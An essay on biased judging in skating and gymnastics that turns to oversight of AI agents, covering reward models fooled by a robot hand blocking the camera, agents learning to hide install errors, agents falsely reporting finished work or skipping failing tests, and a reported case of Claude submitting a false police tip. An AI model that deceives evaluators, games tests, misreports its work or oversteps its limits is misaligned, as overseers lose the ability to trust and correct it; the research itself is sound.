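In the 2003–09 data, having a compatriot among the judges raised a skater's grades of execution and all five component marks then in use. It had no detectable effect on base values or on deductions for obvious faults such as falls.

This result mainly shows that skaters didn't attempt harder programs or fall less often when a compatriot was judging, which supports Zitzewitz's assumption that their higher marks came from the judges. It is only weak evidence that technical panels are unbiased, because the judges don't set base values.

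A better test of the technical panel is whether skaters benefit when its controller comes from their country. Zitzewitz found no statistically significant effect on any part of the score, but gave no estimate of the effect's size. He also usually couldn't identify the technical specialists' countries, so he could have missed a bias among them.

Two things may help explain the controllers' good record. Identifying a triple loop leaves less room for opinion than grading one, and several officials have to settle each call. The panel also passed some doubtful matters to the judges, which made its job easier.

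Separating the two jobs limited how much of the score judges could distort, but it didn't make the judges fairer. Base values and required deductions accounted for about half of the variation in total scores. Relative to the differences between skaters, the compatriot effect on the total was still slightly larger than before the scandal. Judges also disagreed more with one another under the new system, which made a bias of the same size harder to notice. The compatriot effect was largest in ice dance, which emphasizes jumps less and so depends more on the judges' opinions.

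The reform may have done better at keeping difficulty out of the execution grades, which were essentially unrelated to base value within a round. The strong link that Cheng and Gonzalez found involved the component marks.

### Who should pick the judges?

Ski jumping's international federation chooses the judges for competitions such as the Olympics, and Zitzewitz found that it picked those with the smallest past national bias. In figure skating, national federations chose the judges and tended to pick the most biased.

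Selection rules affect judges long before anyone appoints them. A ski jumping judge who hopes to work at the Olympics has to look impartial to the international federation, while a skating judge has to please a national federation that wants medals. Consistent with these incentives, Zitzewitz found that ski jumping judges showed less national bias at lower-level competitions, while skating judges showed more. Some skating judges may have been more biased than they wanted to be.

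The ski jumping pattern also shows a weakness of central appointment. If judges show less bias while they are trying to get chosen, the federation will underestimate how biased they'll be at the Olympics. It could reduce this problem by considering Olympic marks in later appointments, though that wouldn't deter a judge who is about to retire.

Two sports are too few to show that the method of appointment caused the difference, and later evidence suggests that central appointment isn't enough to prevent favouritism. *Nationalistic bias among international experts* reports that ski jumping judges still favoured compatriots. In freeski, the FIS Council appoints the judges and no two judges on a panel may represent the same country, but these rules didn't prevent favouritism either.

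After the 2002 scandal, people discussed having the ISU choose skating judges, but this apparently didn't happen. In 2012, Zitzewitz described a system in which the event's organiser chose the countries that would supply judges, and those countries' federations chose the judges. In 2018, ISU members refused to discuss an urgent proposal to stop presidents of national federations from judging major events. Hersh, in *Feckless ISU members vote to keep allowing indefensible judging conflict of interest*, explains that such a proposal needed four-fifths of the votes to stay on the agenda. I think Hersh is right to be angry, because a federation president's job includes promoting the federation's own skaters, whom the president would be marking against their rivals. A company that picks the people who evaluate its own AI agents has a similar conflict of interest.

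Gymnastics shows the risk of relying on the central body's opinion of which judges are good. In the system that *Judging the Judges* studied, organisers drew the ordinary execution judges at random from accredited judges nominated by national federations. The international federation, FIG, then added two "reference judges" it chose itself. If the reference judges agreed with each other but differed enough from the panel, the final execution score was the average of the panel's score and theirs. Each reference judge's mark then counted for a quarter of the final score, compared with a sixth for each of the three panel marks left after trimming.

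The reference judges in artistic gymnastics were not significantly more accurate than the ordinary judges. In the other disciplines, they were either indistinguishable from the ordinary judges or worse. The study recommended keeping the extra judges but removing their extra power. Central appointment probably works better when it relies on a judge's measured record, as it seems to have done in ski jumping.

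### Measuring a judge's record

The marking score in *Judging the Judges* uses the same unit as the gymnastics figures for national bias, the typical error at each level of performance:

$$m = \frac{\text{judge's mark} - \text{control score}}{\text{typical error}}$$

The control score is usually the panel's median mark. A judge's overall marking score, $M$, is the square root of the average of $m^2$, so large errors count heavily. A perfect judge scores 0 and an average judge scores about 1.

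A men's gymnastics judge might mark two routines 0.3 points too high, one that deserves 8.0 and one that deserves 9.0. The typical error is 0.24 at 8.0 and 0.15 at 9.0, so $m$ is 1.25 for the first routine and 2.0 for the second. The judge's overall score is about 1.67. The same mistake counts for more on the better routine because other judges rarely make an error that large on routines of that quality.

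FIG also wants to detect single suspicious marks, so the system flags any mark whose error exceeds both 0.1 points and twice the typical error multiplied by the judge's own $M$. On a routine worth 9.0, the limit is 0.21 points for a precise judge with an $M$ of 0.7 and 0.45 points for an erratic judge with an $M$ of 1.5. The limit varies by judge because a fixed one would flag erratic judges constantly and might never catch a precise judge who cheats. However, this gives erratic judges more room to hide favouritism, so the rule works only if the federation also penalises a high $M$.

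About 5% of marks trigger the flag. A flag doesn't show intent. FIG reviews performances on video when the judges differ widely, and in very rare cases its disciplinary commission may impose sanctions. FIG can also use $M$ to choose judges for the most important competitions. Heiniger and Mercier use $M$ when estimating national bias, because a small bias is easier to distinguish from noise when the judge is usually precise. The companion paper on other sports, also called *Judging the Judges*, shows how those sports' federations could use the same method.

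The marking score can also reveal problems with training. In artistic gymnastics, female judges were about 15% more accurate than male judges. The men received less training and had to learn six apparatus instead of four. In trampoline, where men and women get the same training, the gap was smaller but didn't disappear.

### Does feedback improve judging?

In *An Efficient Method to Evaluate and Enhance Sport Judges' Performance during Competition*, León-Prados and Ramos tested a gentler audit on 76 experienced acrobatic gymnastics judges. At two European events in 2019, judges received no reports until the competition was over. At the next edition of each event, in 2021, every judge got a confidential report within 12 hours of the end of each day. The report compared the judge's marks and rankings with control scores and gave a red alert if the judge had favoured compatriots by more than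 the permitted margin.

The control score was the average of three senior officials' marks. If the three differed too much, they had to mark the routine again from video.

The judges' average accuracy rose from 0.75 in 2019 to 0.78 in 2021, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the control scores. Agreement on rankings rose from 0.80 to 0.82. Both increases were statistically significant but small, and the two years may have differed in other ways.

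At the 2019 youth competition, judges' accuracy on execution fell from 0.80 in the first part to 0.72 in the second, perhaps because they got tired. At the 2021 championships, accuracy on artistry rose from 0.63 to 0.73. However, León-Prados and Ramos made many such comparisons, and several showed no significant change.

Daily feedback may therefore help judges stay accurate, but the study doesn't show whether it reduces national bias. The reports carried no sanctions, so a judge who favoured compatriots on purpose had little reason to stop. None of the judges disagreed with their reports, which could mean that the reports were right or that the judges didn't want to argue with senior officials.

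Figure skating is also giving more attention to audits. At the ISU's congress in June 2026, its partner Maelstrom presented data-driven analysis of judging performance. In July, the ISU named Emilie Billow as its first head of officials for figure skating, a role meant to strengthen how officials are evaluated. The ISU will also discuss letting skaters contest judges' marks, according to Lenta.ru's *ISU рассмотрит возможность разрешить фигуристам оспаривать оценки судей* (2026), which cites Leena Laaksonen, who chairs the ISU's technical committee for singles and pairs. As with appeals in gymnastics, skaters would have no reason to contest marks that were too high.

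### When checking judges teaches them to agree

The main objection to these audits is that they can penalize a judge for being right. Suppose a routine deserves 8.7, but four of the five judges miss a bent knee and give it 9.0. The median is 9.0, so those four get a perfect marking score for the routine. The fifth judge, who saw the bent knee and gave 8.7, gets a marking score of −2.0. If that judge is usually precise, the system also flags the mark.

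A judge who understands this has reason to guess what the others will give. Cheng and Gonzalez report a similar explanation for why skating judges avoid outlying marks: those who differ widely from the panel don't get assigned to later competitions. A national federation might then want a judge who helps its skaters slightly on every mark without standing out on any. A search for single outliers could easily miss this bias.

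Judges also conform when they know each other's marks. León-Prados and Ramos summarise experiments in gymnastics, judo, rope skipping and synchronised swimming, in which judges' marks varied significantly less if they saw or heard their colleagues' marks after each performance. According to Cheng and Gonzalez, this knowledge influenced synchronised swimming judges' later marks in the competition.

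The experiments suggest that judges used their colleagues' marks as evidence of the right answer, and weren't only trying to fit in. This can be sensible, because a judge who learns that they are 0.3 points stricter than everyone else may have the wrong standard, and correcting it makes the panel more consistent. But if the judge is stricter because they see bent knees that the others miss, the same correction removes the only accurate marks, even though it also makes the panel more consistent.

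León-Prados and Ramos acknowledge that judges may conform to a mistaken panel. They argue that control scores reduce this danger, because a judge who disagrees with the panel may learn that the experts share the judge's view. This depends on the experts being right. *Judging the Judges* found that outside panels and senior juries were generally no more accurate than ordinary judges, and sometimes less accurate. Video should help, but FIG's committees had two to seven reviewers, who sometimes averaged their marks and sometimes talked until they agreed. Some reviewers might also have been friends of the judges they were checking.

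A longer record solves only part of the problem. Over hundreds of routines, an accurate judge will sit on some panels that are too generous and some that are too harsh, and the effects on the judge's record will tend to cancel out. Errors that most judges share won't cancel out, so a judge who regularly notices a fault the others miss will have a bad record throughout their career.

A federation could address these problems without making judges anonymous again. It could hide judges' marks from their colleagues during the competition and publish them with names afterwards. It could also have reviewers separately mark disputed routines from video, without seeing the original marks, before it counts any disagreement against a judge. This would protect judges who expect to disagree with the panel.

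## What do people miss when they see only part of what an AI agent did?

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by having a person repeatedly watch two short video clips and choose the one that came closer to the goal. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the hand ended up moving between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping the object.

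A single camera gives a poor sense of depth, so even a careful rater can mistake a hand in front of an object for a hand around it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

In this kind of training, a few mistaken ratings can affect much of the system's behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and a reward model trained on that feedback scored the rest. For a simulated backflip, a person made about 900 choices in less than an hour, while the system gained about 70 hours of experience. If raters mistake hovering for grasping, the reward model will probably repeat the mistake throughout the practice nobody watches.

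### How a trained system differs from an athlete

The robot hand case seems very similar to the missed grab in Beijing, which looked clean on the judges' only camera feed. But in RLHF, unlike in sport, a high rating directly changes the system that received it.

Suppose that early in training, the hand grasps the object in 2 attempts out of 100 and happens to block the camera's view of it in another 6. Raters approve all eight and reject the rest. Training makes approved behaviour more common, and three-quarters of the approvals went to blocking the view. Blocking is also easier to repeat, because the fingers don't have to close at the right moment. After enough rounds, the hand may do little except block the view. This can happen even if the system controlling the hand has no information about the camera and no goal of deceiving anyone.

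Athletes also adapt to judges, some cynically. But a snowboarder can feel whether their hand is on the board, and a coach further down the course may have seen it miss. The robot hand had no second source of information because it learned only from the ratings. Most AI agents today also learn from other sources, such as automatic tests, so they differ less from athletes in this respect.

Training on ratings removes faults that raters can see, often very effectively. As these faults disappear, a growing share of those that remain are ones raters can't see, so a clean-looking record becomes weaker evidence of good work.

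### What the evaluator sees and what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical theory of this problem under partial observability, where what the evaluator sees isn't enough to establish what happened.

Let $s$ stand for everything that happened in one attempt at a task, and let $G(s)$ be its return, meaning how much the result is really worth to the evaluator. The evaluator doesn't see $s$, only a view of it, $O(s)$. From that view they form a belief $B$, which gives a probability to each course of events $s'$ that might have produced it. The observed return is the average worth of those possibilities, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is:

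$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

If a log could mean either a success worth 10 or a failure worth 0, and the evaluator thinks success is 80% likely, the attempt has an observed return of 8 whether it succeeded or failed.

When people compare two attempts, they can only compare observed returns, so the reward model learns those. A policy, $\pi$, is a system's rule for choosing its actions. Its average true return is $J(\pi)$, and its average observed return is $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$. Developers want the policy with the highest $J$, but RLHF steers the system towards the one with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$, whose behaviour looks best to the people judging it.

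An attempt can look better or worse than it is. Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error, $E^+$, and an underestimation error, $E^-$:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)) \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

Writing $\bar{E}^+$ and $\bar{E}^-$ for a policy's average errors, they then define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy:

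- **Deceptive inflation** means that $\bar{E}^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher. The system looks better, and people overestimate it more.
- **Overjustification** means that $\bar{E}^-$ and $J$ are both lower. People underestimate the system less, but it does worse work.

"Deceptive" describes the effect on the evaluator's beliefs and doesn't imply that the agent intends to deceive. Overjustification is less intuitive as a problem, since informing people is usually good. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets with an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

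### The missing error message

In the main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, software that lets programs run calculations on a graphics card. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent can install CUDA normally, install it with error messages switched off, or skip it. If the installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether error messages are on or off. But if it fails with them off, the log doesn't mention CUDA, just as if the agent had skipped it.

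Suppose that skipping CUDA is worth 0, a failure with a visible error costs $e$, and a hidden failure costs $e + h$, because the user also has to discover the problem. An evaluator who finds no mention of CUDA thinks there is a probability $p_{\text{hide}}$ that the agent hid a failure. A silent log then looks worth $-p_{\text{hide}}(e + h)$, while a visible error looks worth $-e$. Hiding errors therefore looks better whenever

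$$p_{\text{hide}} < \frac{e}{e+h}$$

This condition doesn't depend on the value or likelihood of a successful installation, because hiding errors matters only when the installation fails.

In an example with invented numbers, a success is worth 10, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. The installation works half the time, and the evaluator thinks a log with no installation output is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or a skipped installation.

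| What the agent does | Average true return | Average observed return |
|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA with errors shown | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs CUDA with errors hidden | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Skips CUDA | 0 | −3.0 |

Training favours hiding errors because that looks best to the evaluator, even though showing them is the best policy. The evaluator here is already quite suspicious, but the incentive would disappear only if they thought that more than five out of six silent logs concealed a failure. Lang and colleagues trained small agents on the choices of a simulated evaluator, and the agents switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the theory predicted.

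More suspicion isn't always better, though. In a second example, the agent has to install NumPy, a library for numerical work, and a successful installation normally produces no message. The agent can turn on detailed logging, but the user would rather not read a long log. If the evaluator usually takes silence to mean that the agent skipped the installation, training favours producing the log anyway, which is overjustification. If the evaluator is too trusting, training favours skipping the installation, because the evaluator won't suspect it. The right response to silence depends on the software, so telling evaluators to be more sceptical in general would improve results on one task but worsen them on the other.

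### What the theorem assumes

Lang and colleagues prove that these two failures cover every case in which a partial view leads training to the wrong policy. If one policy is truly best but doesn't look best, and another looks best but isn't, the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the first.

The result follows from the definitions. Any policy's average observed return is its true return plus the overestimation and minus the underestimation:

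$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

The best-looking policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ but a lower $J$, so its $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$ must be higher. This means that $\bar{E}^+$ is higher, $\bar{E}^-$ is lower, or both. A higher $\bar{E}^+$ together with the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is called deceptive inflation, and a lower $\bar{E}^-$ together with the lower $J$ is called overjustification.

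The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same view. Applying it to RLHF also requires assuming unlimited comparisons, training that finds the highest-scoring policy, and evaluators whose choices follow the standard preference formula. Real people choose less consistently than the formula predicts, and Lang and colleagues expect the resulting problems to be at least as bad.

The evaluators also don't know the agent's policy. If they knew it exactly and reasoned perfectly, their estimates would be right on average, even if they saw nothing. Someone who knows that an agent hides every failure can allow for it. But training keeps changing the agent, so an accurate belief about its policy may soon be wrong.

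The theorem doesn't determine how large the damage will be. If the policy that looks best is also the best, a partial view doesn't harm the choice of policy, even if people misjudge individual attempts. The experiments used tiny simulated tasks, so they confirm the logic but don't show how often hidden errors occur in commercial AI agents. Lang and colleagues do cite work by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues in which such behaviour emerged when human evaluators had a partial view or too little time.

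Knowing what evaluators believe doesn't always solve the problem either. Lang and colleagues tested a version of RLHF that took the evaluator's exact beliefs into account, and it found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation looks the same with error messages on or off, so the evaluator's choices can't show how much they would mind the agent switching the messages off.

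Real training data can have the same gap. Lang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs up or down without seeing the web pages the system read, and that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on that feedback.

### Does a fuller trace help people find errors?

The theory takes the evaluator's beliefs as given and doesn't explain how people form them from a real trace. The studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues are a good place to start on that question.

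In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology company used the Magentic-UI agent for several tasks at once. Not counting attempts that ran out of time or hit technical trouble, person and agent together got the pizza order wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, failed to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe website in 5 of 10, and failed to work out the savings on aquarium passes in 10 of 12.

Many of the errors happened because the agent hadn't looked at a small part of the available information. On the recipe site, it usually didn't scroll down to a section whose heading was already visible. In six attempts at the aquarium task, it couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

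These figures don't tell us how good people are at checking, because they also depend on how often the agent made a mistake, and the researchers had chosen tasks that sometimes caused errors. In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore gave 12 people finished tasks and asked whether each result was correct. Participants could always open the full trace, but they also got one of three summaries:

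| Summary | Right about incorrect results | Right about correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

The flowchart gave people the clearest picture of the process, but they were worst at catching errors when they used it. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. But a sensible plan can still fail at a single step. A skater's list of planned jumps, for example, doesn't show whether the skater landed them. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks could explain some of the differences.

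The third study was a better test. Another 12 people judged four results with something close to the original Magentic-UI trace and four with a new interface, and half of the results in each set were wrong. The new interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each one to the relevant part of the trace. Working back from the published averages gives these counts:

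| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong results that people accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct results that people rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong result, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new interface didn't help people catch a single extra error. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms.

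Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the data. People found errors faster (−0.65), their overall accuracy barely changed (0.18), and they were more confident when they missed an error (0.85). All three estimates are uncertain because there were so few participants. The 95% range for speed runs from −1.54 to 0.12, and for accuracy from −0.52 to 0.94, so neither is clearly different from zero. The range for confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero.

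A plausible cause of the higher confidence is the green tick that the interface put beside each requirement the agent had met according to its trace. If the trace was wrong, the tick was wrong too. A tick looks like the result of a check, but it adds no new information about what happened.

People would probably do worse than this in everyday use. Participants had a browser and about five minutes for each result, and many did the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble outside a study.

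### Checks that can't reveal the fault

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found in *Looks Fine to Me* that most people checked for errors, but often in a way that couldn't have revealed the problem.

In one study, 36 people each completed six short Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. The instructions explained that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. Even so, people found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

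In all but six of the 71 cases, people did more than run the automatic checks, but in 23 cases they only did something generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. The supplied example would come out right every time, but entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the defect, because the balance should be zero.

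A check is useful only if the defect would change its result. Rerunning the same example is like replaying the missed grab from the same camera. In 35 cases people did produce evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

Knowledge of Python seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. This doesn't prove that slower checking works better, since fixing a defect takes time too.

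A visible failure may make people more careful for a short while. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people. Overall, people were no better at finding silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

People caught 10 of 36 silent defects before seeing their results halfway through, and 18 of 35 afterward. The feedback may have taught them what to look for, or they may have improved with practice. Their confidence hardly changed.

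Participants in this experiment had reason to stay alert, because two-thirds of the code was defective and they were wearing eye-tracking glasses. Someone whose agent makes one serious mistake in a hundred tasks has much less reason to. In interviews before the experiment, one regular user of AI described becoming "mindless" after seeing that a system was doing a good job.

### Looking only where the agent looked

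A trace can also narrow a person's attention. Tang, Chen and colleagues studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), using websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes for sharing personal data. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, doing eight others. They could stop a recording if they disagreed with the agent.

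People avoided ten of the 16 designs more often when overseeing the agent than when working alone, and two less often. They avoided the other four every time in both conditions. For the boxes ticked in advance, the avoidance rate rose from 33% when working alone to 80% when overseeing the agent. But people overseeing the agent were slightly less likely to notice that a design was manipulative. They reported noticing nothing in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone.

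The two results are compatible, because the higher avoidance rates don't show that people understood the websites better. People often stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and so avoided traps they hadn't recognised. They also lost nothing by stopping, since they were watching a recording of a task they didn't need to finish. And Operator paused for permission before some sensitive actions.

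The gap between 66% and 59% is small, but the participants' explanations support it. Several had looked only at the product the agent selected. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." If an agent buys the third-cheapest flight, an accurate record of the purchase may not show that two flights were cheaper.

Participants in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues similarly complained that they could check particular facts in the agent's answer but couldn't easily tell whether it had searched thoroughly. Even a judge with a bad seat can see the whole performance area, while someone reading a trace usually sees only the places the agent went.

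### When the agent writes its own report

In Lang and colleagues' theory, what the evaluator sees depends on the state of the computer and not directly on the agent's actions. This leaves out an important complication, because real agents often write the summary that people use to judge them, as if a gymnast gave the judges a description of the routine.

Some of the summaries agents give of their work are false. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to find reports of agents departing from what users expected in 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026. Of the 6,623 failures it identified, 17.3% involved an agent misrepresenting something. Most of these, 10.3% of all failures, were false reports of the agent's own actions. In one case, an agent said it had finished a change to 15 files, but it hadn't updated one of them.

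This doesn't mean that 10% of agents' reports are false. The posts came mainly from programming communities, people tend to post about unusual or annoying experiences, and nobody knows how many accurate reports went unmentioned. The posts are also biased in the other direction, because people can post only about false reports they discovered.

Mittal and colleagues then described various failures to 73 experienced users, who rated how serious each would be and how easy it would be to notice. Across 23 kinds of failure, those rated more serious also tended to be rated harder to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean the two orders were exactly opposite. Users rated bypassing a security control, for example, as very serious and hard to notice.

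These are opinions about written scenarios, and experience may explain part of the pattern. People who had encountered a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did people who had only imagined it. Common failures would therefore seem milder and easier to notice than unfamiliar ones. But people could report only the failures they had noticed, so the survey can't show how many users were unaware that security controls in their systems had been bypassed.

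### The shortcuts developers take

Professional software developers should be among the people best able to check an agent's work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers put a lot of effort into instructing agents and agreeing plans with them, but rarely watched an agent while it worked. They did most of their checking afterwards, using four shortcuts.

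The developers treated the agent's plan as a guide to what it had actually done. The flowchart results suggest that this is risky, because a sensible process made people more willing to accept wrong answers. The developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, even though code with silent defects can pass tests. Some recognised this and put their effort into reviewing the tests.

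Another shortcut was to skim the agent's explanations and its list of changes for anything odd, but this misses faults that look normal.

The last was to trust the agent in areas the developer didn't know. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," the developer said. But the Python experiment suggests that people with the least knowledge are the least likely to catch a defect.

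One developer gave two different agents the same instructions and felt more confident when their reports agreed. But two agents can agree and both be wrong if they read the same outdated document, just as judges can if they share a camera feed.

Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that these shortcuts are necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which is partly right. An agent that requires someone to study every step may save no time, and a shortcut that misses an occasional flaw is fine for a prototype. Developers generally checked more carefully when they were changing an existing product, and one developer read and approved every line. But a shortcut is only as reliable as the link between what the person checks and what they care about, and training can weaken that link. If approval depends on a sensible plan and passing tests, a system can earn it by producing both without doing the job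 properly. In one of the posts that Mittal and colleagues collected, a user asked an agent to make some failing tests pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped. The post doesn't show whether human ratings caused this, and training on automatic tests could produce the same behaviour.

### A fake murder tip in the logs

Sometimes the evidence is available but nobody looks at it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a real unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page didn't describe anyone.

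Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The company disclosed it on 9 October, in a report that also described Claude models exploiting software flaws on outside servers and getting around restrictions on paid data. The police said the tip had gone to spam and no one had investigated it, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

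The Philadelphia case differs from that of the robot hand, where raters couldn't see the fault on their video however hard they looked. In Philadelphia the record existed, but Anthropic didn't recognise what it contained for more than two months. Outsiders learn no more from an unread record than from a missing one. Even a full log may not explain why an agent acted, since newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

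The instructions may have made the tip harder to spot. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the instructions told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. A reviewer who searched the logs for logins and purchases would have found nothing wrong with this run. To recognise the problem, someone had to read what the model had written in the form and know it wasn't true. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour.

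## Do an AI system's name and maker sway the people who evaluate it?

Anyone at Anthropic who read the Philadelphia logs knew that an AI had done the work, that the AI was Claude, and that their own employer had made it. Any of these facts could affect their judgement. Researchers have run many experiments on the label "AI", but only a few on the names of particular models and almost none on evaluators' ties to a company.

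### The label "AI"

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) had GPT-4 write its own version of 30 of them. They then asked 556 people which of the two passages fitted the style better. Some people saw no authorship labels, some saw true ones, and some saw swapped ones. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

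| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's version | AI models' choices of GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the true labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. The labels also named GPT-4 and Queneau, so the word "AI" alone doesn't explain the shift in people's choices. Some people may have deferred to a famous writer. Haverals and Martin got similar results with the plainer labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but tested them only on models.

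Labels probably matter less when evaluators have something to check. One of the styles bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt contained nine of them. With true labels, 12 of 31 people chose it, compared with 6 of 33 when it was labeled as written by a human. These samples are too small to show that the false label put people off, but it clearly didn't make them more likely to choose the passage. The models' choices of it rose from 11 of 38 with true labels to 23 of 36 with the false one, and one model's response praised the passage for leaving out the letter.

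In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people rated comments on news stories one at a time, and one group saw no label. This design can show whether people marked the AI down or the human up, which a choice between two labelled passages can't. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as defending a practice because it is traditional. On a scale from 1 to 5, the fallacious comments averaged 2.40 for logic without a label, 2.53 with the label "AI", 3.35 with a human label and 3.37 with "human with AI assistance".

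Sound comments averaged about 3.84 whatever the label. With a human label, a fallacy therefore lowered a comment's rating only about a third as much as it normally did, while the AI label changed this effect very little. People also finished about three minutes sooner when the label indicated that a human was in charge, which suggests that they read less carefully.

This is fairly good news for the oversight of AI agents, since an overseer usually knows the work came from an AI. However, people who saw no label may have suspected an AI anyway.

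Relationship advice gave a different pattern. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) had people rate advice to a friend facing a break-up, half of it written by GPT-4 and half by people. In the first experiment, with 641 people, GPT-4's advice averaged 4.02 out of 5 for quality and the human advice 3.58. The label made no significant difference, but Festor and colleagues had already excluded 288 people who couldn't correctly recall what they had read in the instructions, so the label can't have been very noticeable.

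Festor and colleagues repeated the experiment with 500 people and put the label on every page, with an icon. GPT-4's advice again scored higher, 4.05 to 3.46. This time the label also affected ratings. Advice averaged 3.91 when people thought a human had written it and 3.60 when they thought an AI had. Festor and colleagues emphasise that people preferred GPT-4's advice under both labels. But the label's effect was about half the size of the real difference between the texts, and could easily have reversed the order of two texts closer in quality. The advice was also unusual, because Festor and colleagues had picked the pieces that earlier readers found most human.

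Code review is closer to what an agent's overseer does. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 32 developers reviewed code while a device tracked their eyes. They spent longer looking at code labelled as written by a language model, yet 20 of them said the label hadn't changed how they reviewed. Looking longer doesn't necessarily mean reviewing better, but the result is a good reason not to rely on evaluators when they say a label doesn't affect them.

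A similar effect may occur outside the laboratory. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) found that open-source code draws slightly more questions and comments when its contributors credit an AI. But contributors choose whether to give that credit, so code that credits an AI may differ from other code in more than the label.

### A famous model's name

Findlay's experiment suggests that judges give higher marks to skaters they know, so people might also check a trace less strictly if they know it came from a leading model. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test with people. In it, 162 people each worked with one of six GPT or Claude models on three tasks: recreating a picture, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny acronyms. An introductory page described the model, sometimes falsely, so someone using GPT-3.5 might believe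 it was GPT-5.

Before they started, people who had been told their model was better than it really was rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while people who had been told it was worse rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed as they worked but didn't close, even though the people with inflated expectations were using weaker models on average. The quality of the finished work depended on the real model, and the description had no significant effect on it.

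One sentence in the paper's procedure puts the first questionnaire before the introductory page. If that order were right, the page couldn't have caused the initial gap. That sentence is probably a mistake, because the rest of the paper gives the opposite order and chance would produce such a large gap in perceived intelligence only about once in a thousand studies.

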